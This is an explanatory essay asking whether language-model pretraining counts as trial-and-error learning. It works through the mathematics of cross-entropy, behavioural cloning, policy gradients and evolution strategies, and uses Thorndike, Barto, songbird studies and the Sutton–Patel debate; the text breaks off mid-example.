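# Is next-token pretraining a form of trial and error? Imitation, reinforcement and selection compared

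## How next-token pretraining works, and three ways of learning to compare it with

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a stretch of text is. The first stage of building one, called pretraining, uses most of the computing power. In this stage, the network works through trillions of words of existing text and learns to predict what comes next at every point. Explanations for the public often describe this as guessing. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as "guessing, checking, and updating". BYU-Idaho's *How Large Language Models Are Trained* describes a model that attempts to predict a word, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts its parameters a little. In the New York Times article *Watch an A.I. Learn to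 Write by Reading Nothing but ‘Jane Austen’*, Bhatia (2023) describes the models as "repeatedly guessing the next few letters" and then grading themselves.

Read literally, this describes trial and error, in which a learner tries something, finds out that it was wrong and does better next time. Psychologists and reinforcement-learning researchers use the term more narrowly, and it is not obvious that pretraining fits their usage. Learning procedures differ in whether the learner itself produces the attempt, whether the feedback reveals the right answer or only how good the attempt was, and whether the attempt affects what the learner meets next. The word "guess" does not specify any of these, so placing pretraining among the procedures requires a more detailed description.

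### One step of pretraining

Pretraining uses text cut into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and a language model takes in and produces text as tokens. The full list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (Kasy, *Foundations of machine learning*, Oxford lecture slides, 2027). The larger models that the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026) have 250,624.

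During pretraining, the K2-Horizon models process sequences of 8,192 tokens. Almost every position in a sequence is a training example, in which the tokens before it are the context and the token that actually comes next is the target token. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the target tokens. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

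Suppose the context is "She put the book on the" and only "table", "shelf", "floor" or "piano" could come next. Let their scores be 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 10, 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. In the recorded sentence, the next word is "piano".

The loss measures how badly the network did. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), starts from the general definition of cross-entropy, which compares a predicted distribution with the correct one. When a single token is correct, all terms but one drop out, leaving minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Here that is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats (a nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the other 0.95 among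 the wrong words. Had the sentence continued with "table", the loss would have been −ln 0.50, or about 0.69.

The gradient measures how the loss would change if each score went up slightly. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) includes the short derivation. In terms of the scores *z*, the loss is −*z*(target) + ln Σ exp(*z*). Its derivative with respect to any word's score is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the word's probability and *y* is 1 for the target and 0 for every other word. For the four words, the gradient is therefore (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, −0.95). Training moves against the gradient, so the score of "piano" goes up and the other three scores go down in proportion to their words' probabilities.

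The last column below follows from subtracting the gradient from the scores once, at full size.

| Word | Score | Probability | Gradient on the score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.387 |
| shelf | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.284 |
| floor | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.165 |
| piano (target) | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.165 |

The loss falls from 3.0 to 1.8 nats. "Floor" becomes slightly more probable even though its score falls, because the scores of "table" and "shelf" fall further. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes cross-entropy as forcing the probabilities of competing tokens to decrease, since all probabilities must add up to 1. This is true of their combined probability, which drops here from 0.95 to about 0.84, but not necessarily of each token's probability.

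In a real network, training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the network's weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to the loss. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* also gives the first stage of this calculation. The network produces its scores by comparing an internal vector, which represents the context, with one stored vector per word. The gradient on the internal vector is the sum of the stored vectors, weighted by the same four numbers, so a training step pushes the internal vector towards "piano" and away from the other three words, most strongly from "table". The rest of the network then changes in the direction that would have produced a better internal vector. Each change is tiny, and because the same weights are used in every context, a step taken for this sentence also shifts the predictions for many others.

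The weights change even when the model's most probable word is correct, so it is only loosely correct to say that the model learns from being wrong. If the recorded word had been "table", which the model rated most likely, the gradient would have been (−0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). A low probability for the target is not necessarily a mistake either. The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, which means, as Kasy notes, that its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose "piano" follows such contexts one time in twenty and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. One step in twenty then pushes its score up with a force of 0.95, the other nineteen push it down with a force of 0.05 each, and the two cancel exactly. The probability stays at 0.05, and the model still incurs a loss of 3.0 nats every time "piano" appears.

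### No sampled word, and a context fixed in advance

The network does not pick a word during this step. Its probabilities are used directly to compute the loss, which depends on the probability the model assigned to the correct word, as a footnote in the CSET explainer states. Drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities is called sampling, and Jurafsky and Martin treat it as part of generating text. A finished model writes by sampling a token, appending it to the context and computing the next probabilities from the longer context.

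The next exercise has the context "She put the book on the piano", even though the model gave "table" ten times the probability of "piano". In Jurafsky and Martin's words, "we ignore what the model predicted for the next word" and supply the correct history. Training this way, with every context taken from the recorded text and never from the model's own output, is called teacher forcing. CSET's example, the first line of "Mary had a little lamb", works the same way. After the exercise on "had", the next context is "Mary had", whatever the model predicted.

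Teacher forcing lets the computer work on all positions in a sequence at once, because the whole sequence is available from the start. A mask stops each position from drawing on later tokens. CSET simplifies this process when it describes the model as predicting one word, adjusting, and then going on to the next. Training software averages the loss over a whole batch of text and then changes the weights once.

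### Imitation learning

Imitation learning is widely used in robotics and autonomous driving. An expert, someone who can already do the task, performs it while a machine records each situation (the state) and what the expert did in it (the action). The aim is to produce a policy that behaves as the expert did. A policy is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the most direct method, behavioural cloning, as ordinary supervised learning on these recorded pairs. For example, one pair might consist of a camera image of a bend in the road and the driver's action, turning the wheel ten degrees to the left. Training computes the probability that the policy gives to "ten degrees left" for that image, adjusts the weights to raise it, and moves on to the next image. The car doesn't have to drive during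 training. The method assumes that the expert acts optimally, so it treats the recorded action as correct, and it uses no reward.

For text, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the objective of behavioural cloning as minus the log-probability of the recorded action, summed over all recorded steps. When the actions are tokens, this is the pretraining loss. On this view, the training corpus is a vast set of demonstrations of human behaviour. Sriraman and colleagues model the expert as noisy, partly because human text contains errors, typos and inconsistencies.

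Behavioural cloning is *offline*, meaning that the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. In *online* imitation learning, the learner acts, and the expert then shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Language-model developers use a version of this called on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model predicts the next token at each position. The learner's behaviour determines which situations come up, but the answers still come from the expert.

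### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts, without anyone demonstrating the right action. It samples a complete attempt, called a rollout, and the rollout receives a score, called the reward. An update then makes the attempts with higher rewards more probable.

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gets there by a half-way stage, rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a person or another model ranks them, and the best answer goes into the training data as if a human had written it. The discarded answers teach the model nothing. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses every answer and multiplies its log-probability by its reward. In practice developers first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward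 to expect for that prompt, because this makes the updates less erratic. For a single rollout the loss becomes

−(reward − baseline) × log-probability of the rollout

and the gradient of this expression is the basic policy-gradient update.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model samples four worked answers (rollouts), one of which reaches 408. A checking program gives that rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, as a baseline gives the correct rollout a weight of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout, including any clumsy or needless ones, and lowers the probability of every token in the failed rollouts, including the correct steps before a mistake. If all four had been wrong, every weight would have been zero and the model would not have changed. The updated model then samples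 new rollouts. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current model.

The reward can come from several sources, including an automatic check of the result, as in the multiplication example, and a reward model, which is a second network that developers fit to human judgements about which of two answers is better. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *K2-Horizon*, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer in which it can run programs), and a verifier scores the outcome. The model's actions affect what it reads next, since a different search query brings back different pages. This also happens on a smaller scale without an environment, because by the tenth token of a rollout, the context includes nine tokens that the model itself sampled.

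The blog post *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares the loops of pretraining and reinforcement learning in simplified code. Both loops go through a sequence one token at a time and call the same function, which makes each token more likely to follow the tokens before it. Pretraining takes the sequence from an existing document, while in reinforcement learning the model generates it and the reward determines how strong the function's effect is. The comparison does not settle how much the two updates differ mathematically.

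### Selection by evolution strategies

Evolution strategies vary the model itself. Training perturbs the weights at random, scores each variant and moves towards the variants that scored well. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) sets out one round as follows. Start from a parent model with weights θ. Draw *N* random vectors ε₁ to ε_N, each with one entry per weight, multiply them by a small scale σ, and add each to θ to obtain *N* offspring. Run every offspring on the task and record its reward. Convert the rewards to standard form by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Then change the parent by the average of the random vectors, each weighted by the standardised reward *Z* of its offspring:

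θ ← θ + α · (1/*N*) · Σ *Z*ᵢ εᵢ

where α sets the size of the step. *EA4LLM* (2025) gives essentially the same formula and credits the estimator to work that Tim Salimans and colleagues published in 2017.

For example, suppose the formula is applied to a single weight, and four offspring with random shifts of +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1 earn rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The standardised rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The average product of shift and standardised reward is 0.71, so the weight goes up. The best and worst offspring contribute equally to this increase, because raising the weight helped as much as lowering it hurt.

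The procedure doesn't use backpropagation. It needs only one number per offspring, so it can work with a reward that has no usable gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) stresses that variation comes first and selection by reward follows. It also contrasts evaluating a whole pattern of behaviour with reinforcing single actions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) distinguishes evolution strategies, which explore by varying the parameters, from the usual reinforcement-learning methods, which explore by varying the actions of one model.

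Evolution strategies only partly resemble biological evolution. In older versions, the best offspring survive and the parent moves to their average position. The modern version discards no offspring outright. *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) suggests picturing the offspring as particles scattered around the parent, each with a mass equal to its reward. The update points from the cloud's unweighted centre to its centre of mass, and a single merged parent begins the next round.

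### Where the methods stand in the training of a 2026 model

Textbooks such as Jurafsky and Martin's list three stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on instructions, and a last stage that uses human preferences. The NVIDIA paper *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now also go through "midtraining" between pretraining and the later stages. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Zanette (2026) gives the typical sequence as pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with both the data and the learning algorithm changing along the way, though Zanette argues that the change of algorithm is not fundamental.

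The largest K2-Horizon model, with about 375 billion parameters, gives an idea of the relative size of the training stages. Its pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens. Midtraining continued with the same next-token objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of AI agents at work. The developers then used reinforcement learning to produce five specialist models, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged their weights into one model. A final round of supervised fine-tuning dealt with remaining weaknesses. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

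About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic (machine-made), so "existing text" needs a qualification. These tokens are still fixed text for the model in training, which did not produce them as attempts of its own and does not alter them with its predictions.

Patel calls supervised fine-tuning the same thing as pretraining, since the model learns to predict the next token with the same loss, but on a much smaller and better set of examples. These are typically prompts with good answers written by people or stronger AI systems. The main technical difference is that developers usually compute the loss only on the answer. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe, for example, uses about nine million fine-tuning examples and assigns zero loss to user messages, system instructions and tool outputs. The model uses these as context but isn't trained to predict them.

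The order of the later stages varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces the published recipe of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model: a small round of supervised fine-tuning, then large-scale reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning on the best outputs of the reinforced model, then reinforcement learning again. In the third step, the model learns to copy successful attempts recorded from its own earlier training, using the ordinary next-token loss. Some pipelines, such as Olmo 3's, also include a stage in which the model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. None of these models has a stage that uses evolution strategies, though researchers have recently returned to them as an alternative to backpropagation for fine-tuning existing models.

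## What "trial and error" means, and which parts of it pretraining has

The phrase "trial and error" entered psychology in the 1890s, when the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan used it for the way animals solve practical problems. Its standard meaning comes from experiments that the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published in 1898. Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. Each box had a catch that a cat could open by, for example, pulling a loop of wire or stepping on a pedal. On the first trial, a cat would typically claw, bite and squeeze at everything within reach until it happened to work the catch. Thorndike then put it back and timed the next escape. Over many trials the useless movements dropped out, and escape times fell from minutes to seconds. They fell gradually and unevenly, so Thorndike concluded that the cats had not suddenly understood the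 catch.

Thorndike also tried showing cats how to escape. He let some watch another cat do it and moved the paws of others through the right action, but reported that neither helped. Later researchers found animals that do learn by watching, but from these experiments on, psychologists treated imitation and trial and error as rival explanations of how an animal had learned something.

In 1911 Thorndike stated the main result as the law of effect, which Barto (2019) quotes in full in *Reinforcement Learning*. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur in it. Discomfort has the opposite effect. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes. Psychologists have disputed and amended the law, for instance because reward and punishment differ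 in their effects, but Barto treats it as the basic principle of reinforcement learning.

### Error correction is something else

In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who later shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, read through the early literature on machine learning. They were surprised to find that researchers who had set out to build trial-and-error learners had mostly built something else. Barto attributes this to the two meanings of the word "error".

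In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label that gives the right output. An error is the mismatch between the system's output and the label, so computing it requires knowing both. The law of effect involves only a degree of satisfaction or discomfort with what the animal did. Reinforcement learning turns this into a number, the reward, which comes from a "critic". Barto compares this critic to a film critic, who can give a film a low score without any concrete idea of how it could have been better. The film critic could even go by an audience's reactions without watching the film. Similarly, it is possible to judge a body movement without knowing which nerve signals produced it. Although "trial and error" is the established phrase, Barto thinks "evaluation" or "test" would have been a better word than "error".

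*Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, lecture slides from Marmara University, defines purely instructive feedback as feedback that indicates the correct action regardless of the action taken, and purely evaluative feedback as feedback that depends entirely on the action taken. Barto uses related terms for the whole learning process. He calls supervised learning *instructional* because the labels directly specify the outputs, and reinforcement learning *selectional* because, like natural selection, it has to generate a variety of alternatives, try them out and select among them.

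Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004), illustrate the difference with someone looking for a place with good mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows how good the present spot is, but not which way to move to find a better one. The person has to walk around, and can then go straight back to the place that worked. In a supervised version of the task, someone would tell the person where reception is best in several example areas. The recorded word "piano", in the exercise about where she put the book, is this second kind of information.

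Error correction has long been confused with trial and error. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff presented ADALINE, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs. After each example, their learning rule changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the label and the output. They compared this to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation with the structure of the worker". Barto comments that they were "clearly describing error correction but calling it trial and error". The pretraining gradient, *p* − *y*, is also a difference between an output and a label, so popular accounts of a model that guesses and is wrong repeat the same confusion.

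Widrow later studied actual trial-and-error learning, which he called learning with a critic, as opposed to learning with a teacher. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) had an adaptive unit play blackjack with no prior knowledge of the game or its objective. The unit adapted as if its decisions had been the desired responses after a win, and as if the opposite decisions had been after a loss. Its play came close to the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out.

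The blackjack player still adjusted its weights towards a "desired response", as a supervised learner does. But the desired response was the player's own decision if it won the game, and the opposite decision if it lost. To tell whether a procedure is trial and error, we therefore need to know where the desired response came from, not just the form of the weight update.

Barto concedes that a critic may know the right answer and compute the reward by comparing the learner's action with it. For example, a program that grades a language model's attempts at 17 × 24 compares each result with 408. This is still trial and error, because the model receives only the grade. A procedure is supervised when the update uses the right answer itself, rather than only feedback computed from it.

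### Four tests

These definitions can be broken down into four tests, for attempt, variation, evaluation and consequences.

An *attempt* is something the learner itself does in response to the situation, such as Thorndike's cat clawing at the wire or a model in reinforcement learning writing an answer.

*Variation* means that the learner can respond to the same situation in different ways. Barto and Dietterich stress that trials need not be random. The learner can use a great deal of knowledge to choose them, or even follow a deterministic rule, as long as it cannot already deduce how they will turn out. Variation is necessary because the learner cannot tell which of two alternatives is better without examining both. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with looking up "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory, where a searcher can recognise the right entry without checking the others. Pretraining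 is like the directory search, because the text identifies the target token and the learner does not have to compare alternatives to find out which token is correct.

*Evaluation* means that the feedback scores what the learner did and leaves open what would have been right.

A learner's actions have *consequences* if they affect what happens next. Psychologists use this test to distinguish instrumental conditioning, where the animal's action is critical to what follows, as in Thorndike's boxes, from Pavlovian conditioning, where it has no influence. Pavlov's dog learns to anticipate food after the signal, but gets the food whether or not it salivates. Pretraining is like Pavlovian conditioning in this respect, since the text continues with "piano" whatever the network computed.

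| Method | Attempt | Variation | Evaluation | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No: the network computes probabilities and picks no token | No: one set of probabilities per context | In part: the loss is a score, but the target token enters the update | No: the recorded text supplies the next context |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No: the example answer is already there | No | In part, as in pretraining | No: the example answer supplies the next context |
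| Reinforcement learning on model answers | Yes: a sampled answer | Yes: several answers to one prompt | Yes: a reward for each answer | Yes: sampled tokens become context, and the answer determines the reward |
| Evolution | Yes: an altered organism or set of weights, which then acts | Yes: mutations or random changes to the weights | Yes: survival and reproduction, or a reward for each variant | Yes: success shapes the next generation |

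Barto names one more ingredient, memory. Thorndike wrote of "selecting and connecting", and a learner has to connect the successful action with the situation so that it searches less next time. Barto therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from evolutionary algorithms, which typically don't directly link situations to actions. All the machine-learning methods in the table store what they learn in weights, so we can't use memory to classify pretraining.

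One objection to the entries for pretraining is that the model's whole set of probabilities counts as an attempt. A weather forecaster who gives rain a five per cent chance has surely attempted something, and the logarithmic loss is a standard way to score such forecasts. If so, pretraining does include attempts and evaluates them, but it still lacks variation. The network does not try giving "piano" a probability of 0.05, then 0.10, and keep whichever produced the lower loss. Because the target is known and the loss is a differentiable function of the network's scores for the possible next tokens, calculus gives the effect of raising each score on the loss without a trial.

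Some procedures have only some of the features of trial and error. In active learning, a form of supervised learning that Barto and Dietterich mention, the learner's choices have consequences because they influence which examples it gets, but the feedback consists of correct answers. On-policy distillation has attempts, variation and consequences, since the student model writes its own text, but the teacher model's predictions instruct the student instead of scoring it. Pretraining is further from trial and error than either, since it has any of the four only if a forecast counts as an attempt.

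### What counts as one trial

The answers also depend on the size of the unit one examines, which Barto and Dietterich call the grain size of behaviour. For the person with the phone, the unit could be a step in some direction, reinforced when reception improves, or the choice of a place to call from, reinforced when the call succeeds. In language-model training, a trial could be a token, a whole answer, a change to the weights or an entire training run.

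The table describes pretraining at the level of the token. The natural unit of reinforcement learning is the whole answer, which has no equivalent in pretraining because the model does not write anything. At the level of whole answers, though, supervised fine-tuning can be one half of a trial-and-error process, as in rejection sampling. Training on the chosen answer is plain copying by itself, but combined with the sampling and ranking that come before it, it passes all four tests, much as the blackjack player did when it adopted its own winning decisions as desired responses.

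Widrow and Hoff describe a boss who experiments with "the structure of the worker", which suggests that the trials could be changes to the weights. A boss who changed one weight at a time, and kept each change only if the average error fell, would be using trial and error. Evolution strategies work similarly, but make random changes to all the weights at once. ADALINE's rule and backpropagation don't need to do this, because they calculate a helpful direction before changing any weights. As Sutton says in the podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (Sequoia Capital, 2026), "You only move in a direction if you know it's the helpful one." The standard update also doesn't undo a change if the model does badly on the next batch of text.

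The one real source of variation among the weights is their small random starting values. In the 2026 talk *Richard Sutton: AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton explains that backpropagation is deterministic and that the network does not learn well unless developers set these starting weights properly. This variation comes only once, at the beginning, and its effect wears off. Sutton's group has published an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a little-used neuron to new random weights. In the Sequoia Capital episode, Sutton describes the new neurons as the "generate" half of generate-and-test and ordinary backpropagation as the "test" half. On this view, standard pretraining generates random proposals once, at the start, and then only refines them.

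Trial and error is easiest to find at the level of whole training runs. Developers train models on different mixtures of data, compare the results and keep the better recipe. Each run is an attempt that differs from the others, developers evaluate it by its final loss or a benchmark score, and the outcome determines what they try next. In the conversation with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked whether the loss curve doesn't determine which of two datasets is better. Javed replied by asking who would generate the datasets if all the engineers went on vacation. This is real trial and error, but the learner is the development team, and the model within any one run still learns by error correction.

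### Young songbirds

Thorndike's contrast between imitation and trial and error leaves out learners that use trial and error to imitate, as many songbirds do. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually its father. It then begins to sing in a quiet, highly variable babble, and over weeks of practice its song comes to resemble the adult's. The bird has to hear itself for practice to work. In the 1960s Masakazu Konishi deafened young white-crowned sparrows that had heard an adult's song but had not begun to practise it, and they never developed normal song.

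The bird is trying to imitate a song it has memorised. To reproduce that sound, it must send a pattern of commands to the muscles of its breathing and vocal organs, and hearing the adult does not reveal those commands. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, describes this as the distal error problem, in which the standard of correctness exists but in different terms from those in which the learner must act. The bird can detect a mismatch in the sound, but cannot tell from it which muscle to use differently.

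Barto's example is a simulated arm that learns to reach for points in space. The desired position of the hand is known, but not the six numbers that the controller, a neural network, must output to shape the forces on the joints. So each output neuron adds a random number to what it would otherwise have produced. After the movement, the controller receives a score, which is at its maximum of one if the hand stops exactly at the target. If the score is good, the weights shift so that the next output is closer to the randomly altered one, and if it is bad, they shift away from it. The random variation shrinks as learning proceeds. After a few thousand movements, the arm reached fairly accurately, even to positions it had not practised. The method was trial and error even though the score came from a known target, as in Barto's later concession.

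A learner could also solve this problem without trial and error. Barto notes that it could first build a model of how its commands affect its movements, then use that model to translate an error in the result into corrections to the commands. A bird could in principle do the same with its voice. An experiment by Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard (2007) on adult Bengalese finches gives better evidence that birds can learn from evaluation alone. The pitch of a syllable varies slightly each time a finch sings it. Tumer and Brainard played a short burst of noise whenever the pitch fell on one side of a threshold, and the birds shifted their pitch to avoid the noise. The noise gave no example of a better syllable, so the birds had to find one among their own variations.

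Like the young finch, a language model in pretraining is supposed to reproduce what others have produced, but it doesn't have the finch's problem. Its outputs are scores for tokens and the target is a token, so the error is already in the right terms. Every operation between the weights and the scores is also known, so backpropagation can carry the error back to the weights. Pretraining can therefore imitate without searching. Imitation describes a learner's goal, which it may reach by instruction or by trial and error.

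### Sutton and Patel on whether language models have goals

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who wrote about GRAPE) and his guest, Sutton, argued over this point in the September 2025 episode *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that a language model early in training guesses a token and the actual token turns out to be different, much as a child tries to say a word and it comes out wrong. He called this "very short-horizon RL". Sutton had just objected to the comparison with children. Infants may want to make the sounds they hear, he said, but they have no targets for their movements.

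Sutton and Javed developed the objection in 2026. A pupil can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the pupil which muscle movements will pronounce the word. Javed added that exactly copying the movements of Sutton's mouth, tongue and vocal cords would produce a different sound, because Javed's body is different. The child in Patel's comparison, like the finch, is therefore not given the correct muscle commands, whereas the language model is given the output it should have favoured. Sutton goes too far in telling Patel that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation", because songbirds plainly imitate. Their imitation is still consistent with the narrower claim that nobody supplies animals with correct muscle commands.

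About a week after the interview, Patel (2025) put the case more strongly in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*: "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL. The episode is a token long." He describes the model as making a conjecture about the next token and receiving reward in proportion to how well it predicted.

Treating each token as a separate episode deals with part of the test of consequences. An episode that ends after one token has no later steps for the model to influence, so it doesn't matter that the recorded text supplies the next context. But in reinforcement learning, even a one-step episode contains an action, and the reward depends on which action the learner took. The model takes no action in pretraining. Patel's "conjecture" is the full set of probabilities, and the update makes "piano" more probable although the model never tried "piano" or any other word.

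Patel's description fits a procedure that someone could run. Barto and Dietterich point out that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement-learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards. They add that it is not clear why anyone would want to do this, since the new task is harder, and that reinforcement-learning tasks can't in general be turned into supervised ones. The conversion shows that the two kinds of learning can share an objective, but it doesn't show that pretraining reaches that objective by trying things out.

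Sutton argues that language models have no goal and that there is no ground truth for what they say. Both claims are hard to assess until we distinguish predicting recorded text from acting in a conversation.

Pretraining on recorded text has ground truth by Sutton's own criterion, although he denies it. He told Patel that a learner who models the world has ground truth because it predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token and is then checked against the token that actually follows. When Sutton said that language models are not surprised by what happens and don't change in response, Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly "updating on the surprise". That describes pretraining correctly, since the loss measures surprise and the weights change accordingly. But this ground truth is only about what somebody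 wrote, as Patel concedes in the essay, so a recorded falsehood works as a target just as well as a recorded fact.

In a conversation, the next token has a different role, which Sutton described to Patel as "what they should say", in contrast to what the world will give them in response. There is no recorded continuation to compare it with. The model samples a word, and the word changes what the other person writes next, so the exchange has attempts, variation and consequences. But it lacks evaluation that leads to learning, because the weights ordinarily stay the same whether the person is delighted or annoyed. Sutton's complaint that a model will "not get feedback about what the right thing to say is" is accurate for this setting.

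In a similar dispute over goals, Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal, and Sutton answered, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Sutton was applying the test of consequences, which pretraining fails. His further statement that language models have no "sense of better or worse" is too strong for pretraining, because the loss ranks any two sets of probabilities exactly. Pretraining therefore has a standard of success, but meeting it never involves causing anything to happen. Sutton also allowed in the interview that models trained on mathematics problems can have the goal of finding the proof, so the disagreement about goals does not extend to everything developers do after pretraining.

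Much of what Patel wants to establish doesn't depend on the one-token episode. The essay's practical argument is that imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. Patel writes that nobody knows how to train a model by reinforcement to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad without pretraining, because the model wouldn't succeed often enough to learn from its successes. AlphaGo, which started from human games of Go and improved by playing, was superhuman, even though AlphaZero later did better without human games. These are reasons to think the two kinds of learning complement each other, and they would hold just as well if the two were entirely different.

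Sutton's 2026 talk on creativity and discovery describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, a pattern Sutton sees in natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. A generative model has variation when it runs, because it samples. But in Sutton's view, supervised pretraining gives it no way to evaluate what it generates, so it can't selectively retain the good results. When a user asks for several pictures and picks the best one, the user supplies the evaluation, and the user and the model make a discovery together. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026) notes that Sutton limits this criticism to "ordinary" generative AI. Sutton considers some systems capable of real discovery, including AlphaProof, which searches for formal mathematical proofs, and Claude Code, a programming agent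 built on a language model.

In July 2026 Sutton left the company Keen to found a laboratory and build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Three days after Constantin's report, Sutton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that models trained mainly on human data lack goals and rewards and have difficulty confirming facts for themselves (Jin, 2026, *强化学习之父*, "The father of reinforcement learning"). He had taken the same position in 2025, but in the conversation with Sequoia Capital he puts more weight on what happens once people use a model, and his main objection is that "the weights never change".

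Javed acknowledged an exception in the same conversation. The company Cursor makes a programming tool that suggests the next piece of code as a person types, and it uses data from many users to update the model behind the suggestions. He considers this a real but inefficient case of continual learning, because one programmer's corrections count for little among those of thousands of others.

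## Algebra: when copying a token and guessing it give the same update

Dwarkesh Patel's claim that imitation is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long can be stated exactly in mathematics. If a model guesses the next token and receives a suitable reward, its average update equals the pretraining update, even though pretraining involves no guess. *Diversity or Precision?* derives this in a few lines.

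### The derivation

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives to token *a* in some context, and let *t* be the target token. Pretraining moves the weights in the direction ∇ ln *p*(*t*), where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the weights. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

∇ ln *p*(*t*) = ∇*p*(*t*) / *p*(*t*)

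We can write the right-hand side as a sum over the whole vocabulary. The symbol 1[*a* = *t*] equals 1 for the target and 0 for every other token, so all terms but one vanish:

∇ ln *p*(*t*) = Σₐ 1[*a* = *t*] · ∇*p*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)

The rule about logarithms also works in reverse, so ∇*p*(*a*) equals *p*(*a*) · ∇ ln *p*(*a*). Substituting this gives

∇ ln *p*(*t*) = Σₐ *p*(*a*) · (1[*a* = *t*] / *p*(*a*)) · ∇ ln *p*(*a*)

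Every term now contains the factor *p*(*a*), which is how often the model would pick *a* if it sampled a token. A sum weighted in this way is an average over sampled tokens:

∇ ln *p*(*t*) = average over sampled *a* of *r*(*a*) · ∇ ln *p*(*a*)

where *r*(*a*) is 1/*p*(*a*) if *a* is the target and 0 otherwise. This is the policy gradient for a one-token episode with reward *r*. The left-hand side is the pretraining update, and the steps in between only multiply and divide by the same probability.

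*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same formula for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) through importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. Each sample's weight is its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. The recorded data give the target a probability of 1 and the model gives it *p*, so the weight is 1/*p*. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler description, in which the actions come from the recorded data and each has a weight of 1, because the factor 1/*p* is needed only if the samples come from the model.

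### Guessing "piano"

In the earlier example, the model gave "table", "shelf", "floor" and "piano" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the pretraining update pushed their scores by (−0.50, −0.30, −0.15, +0.95).

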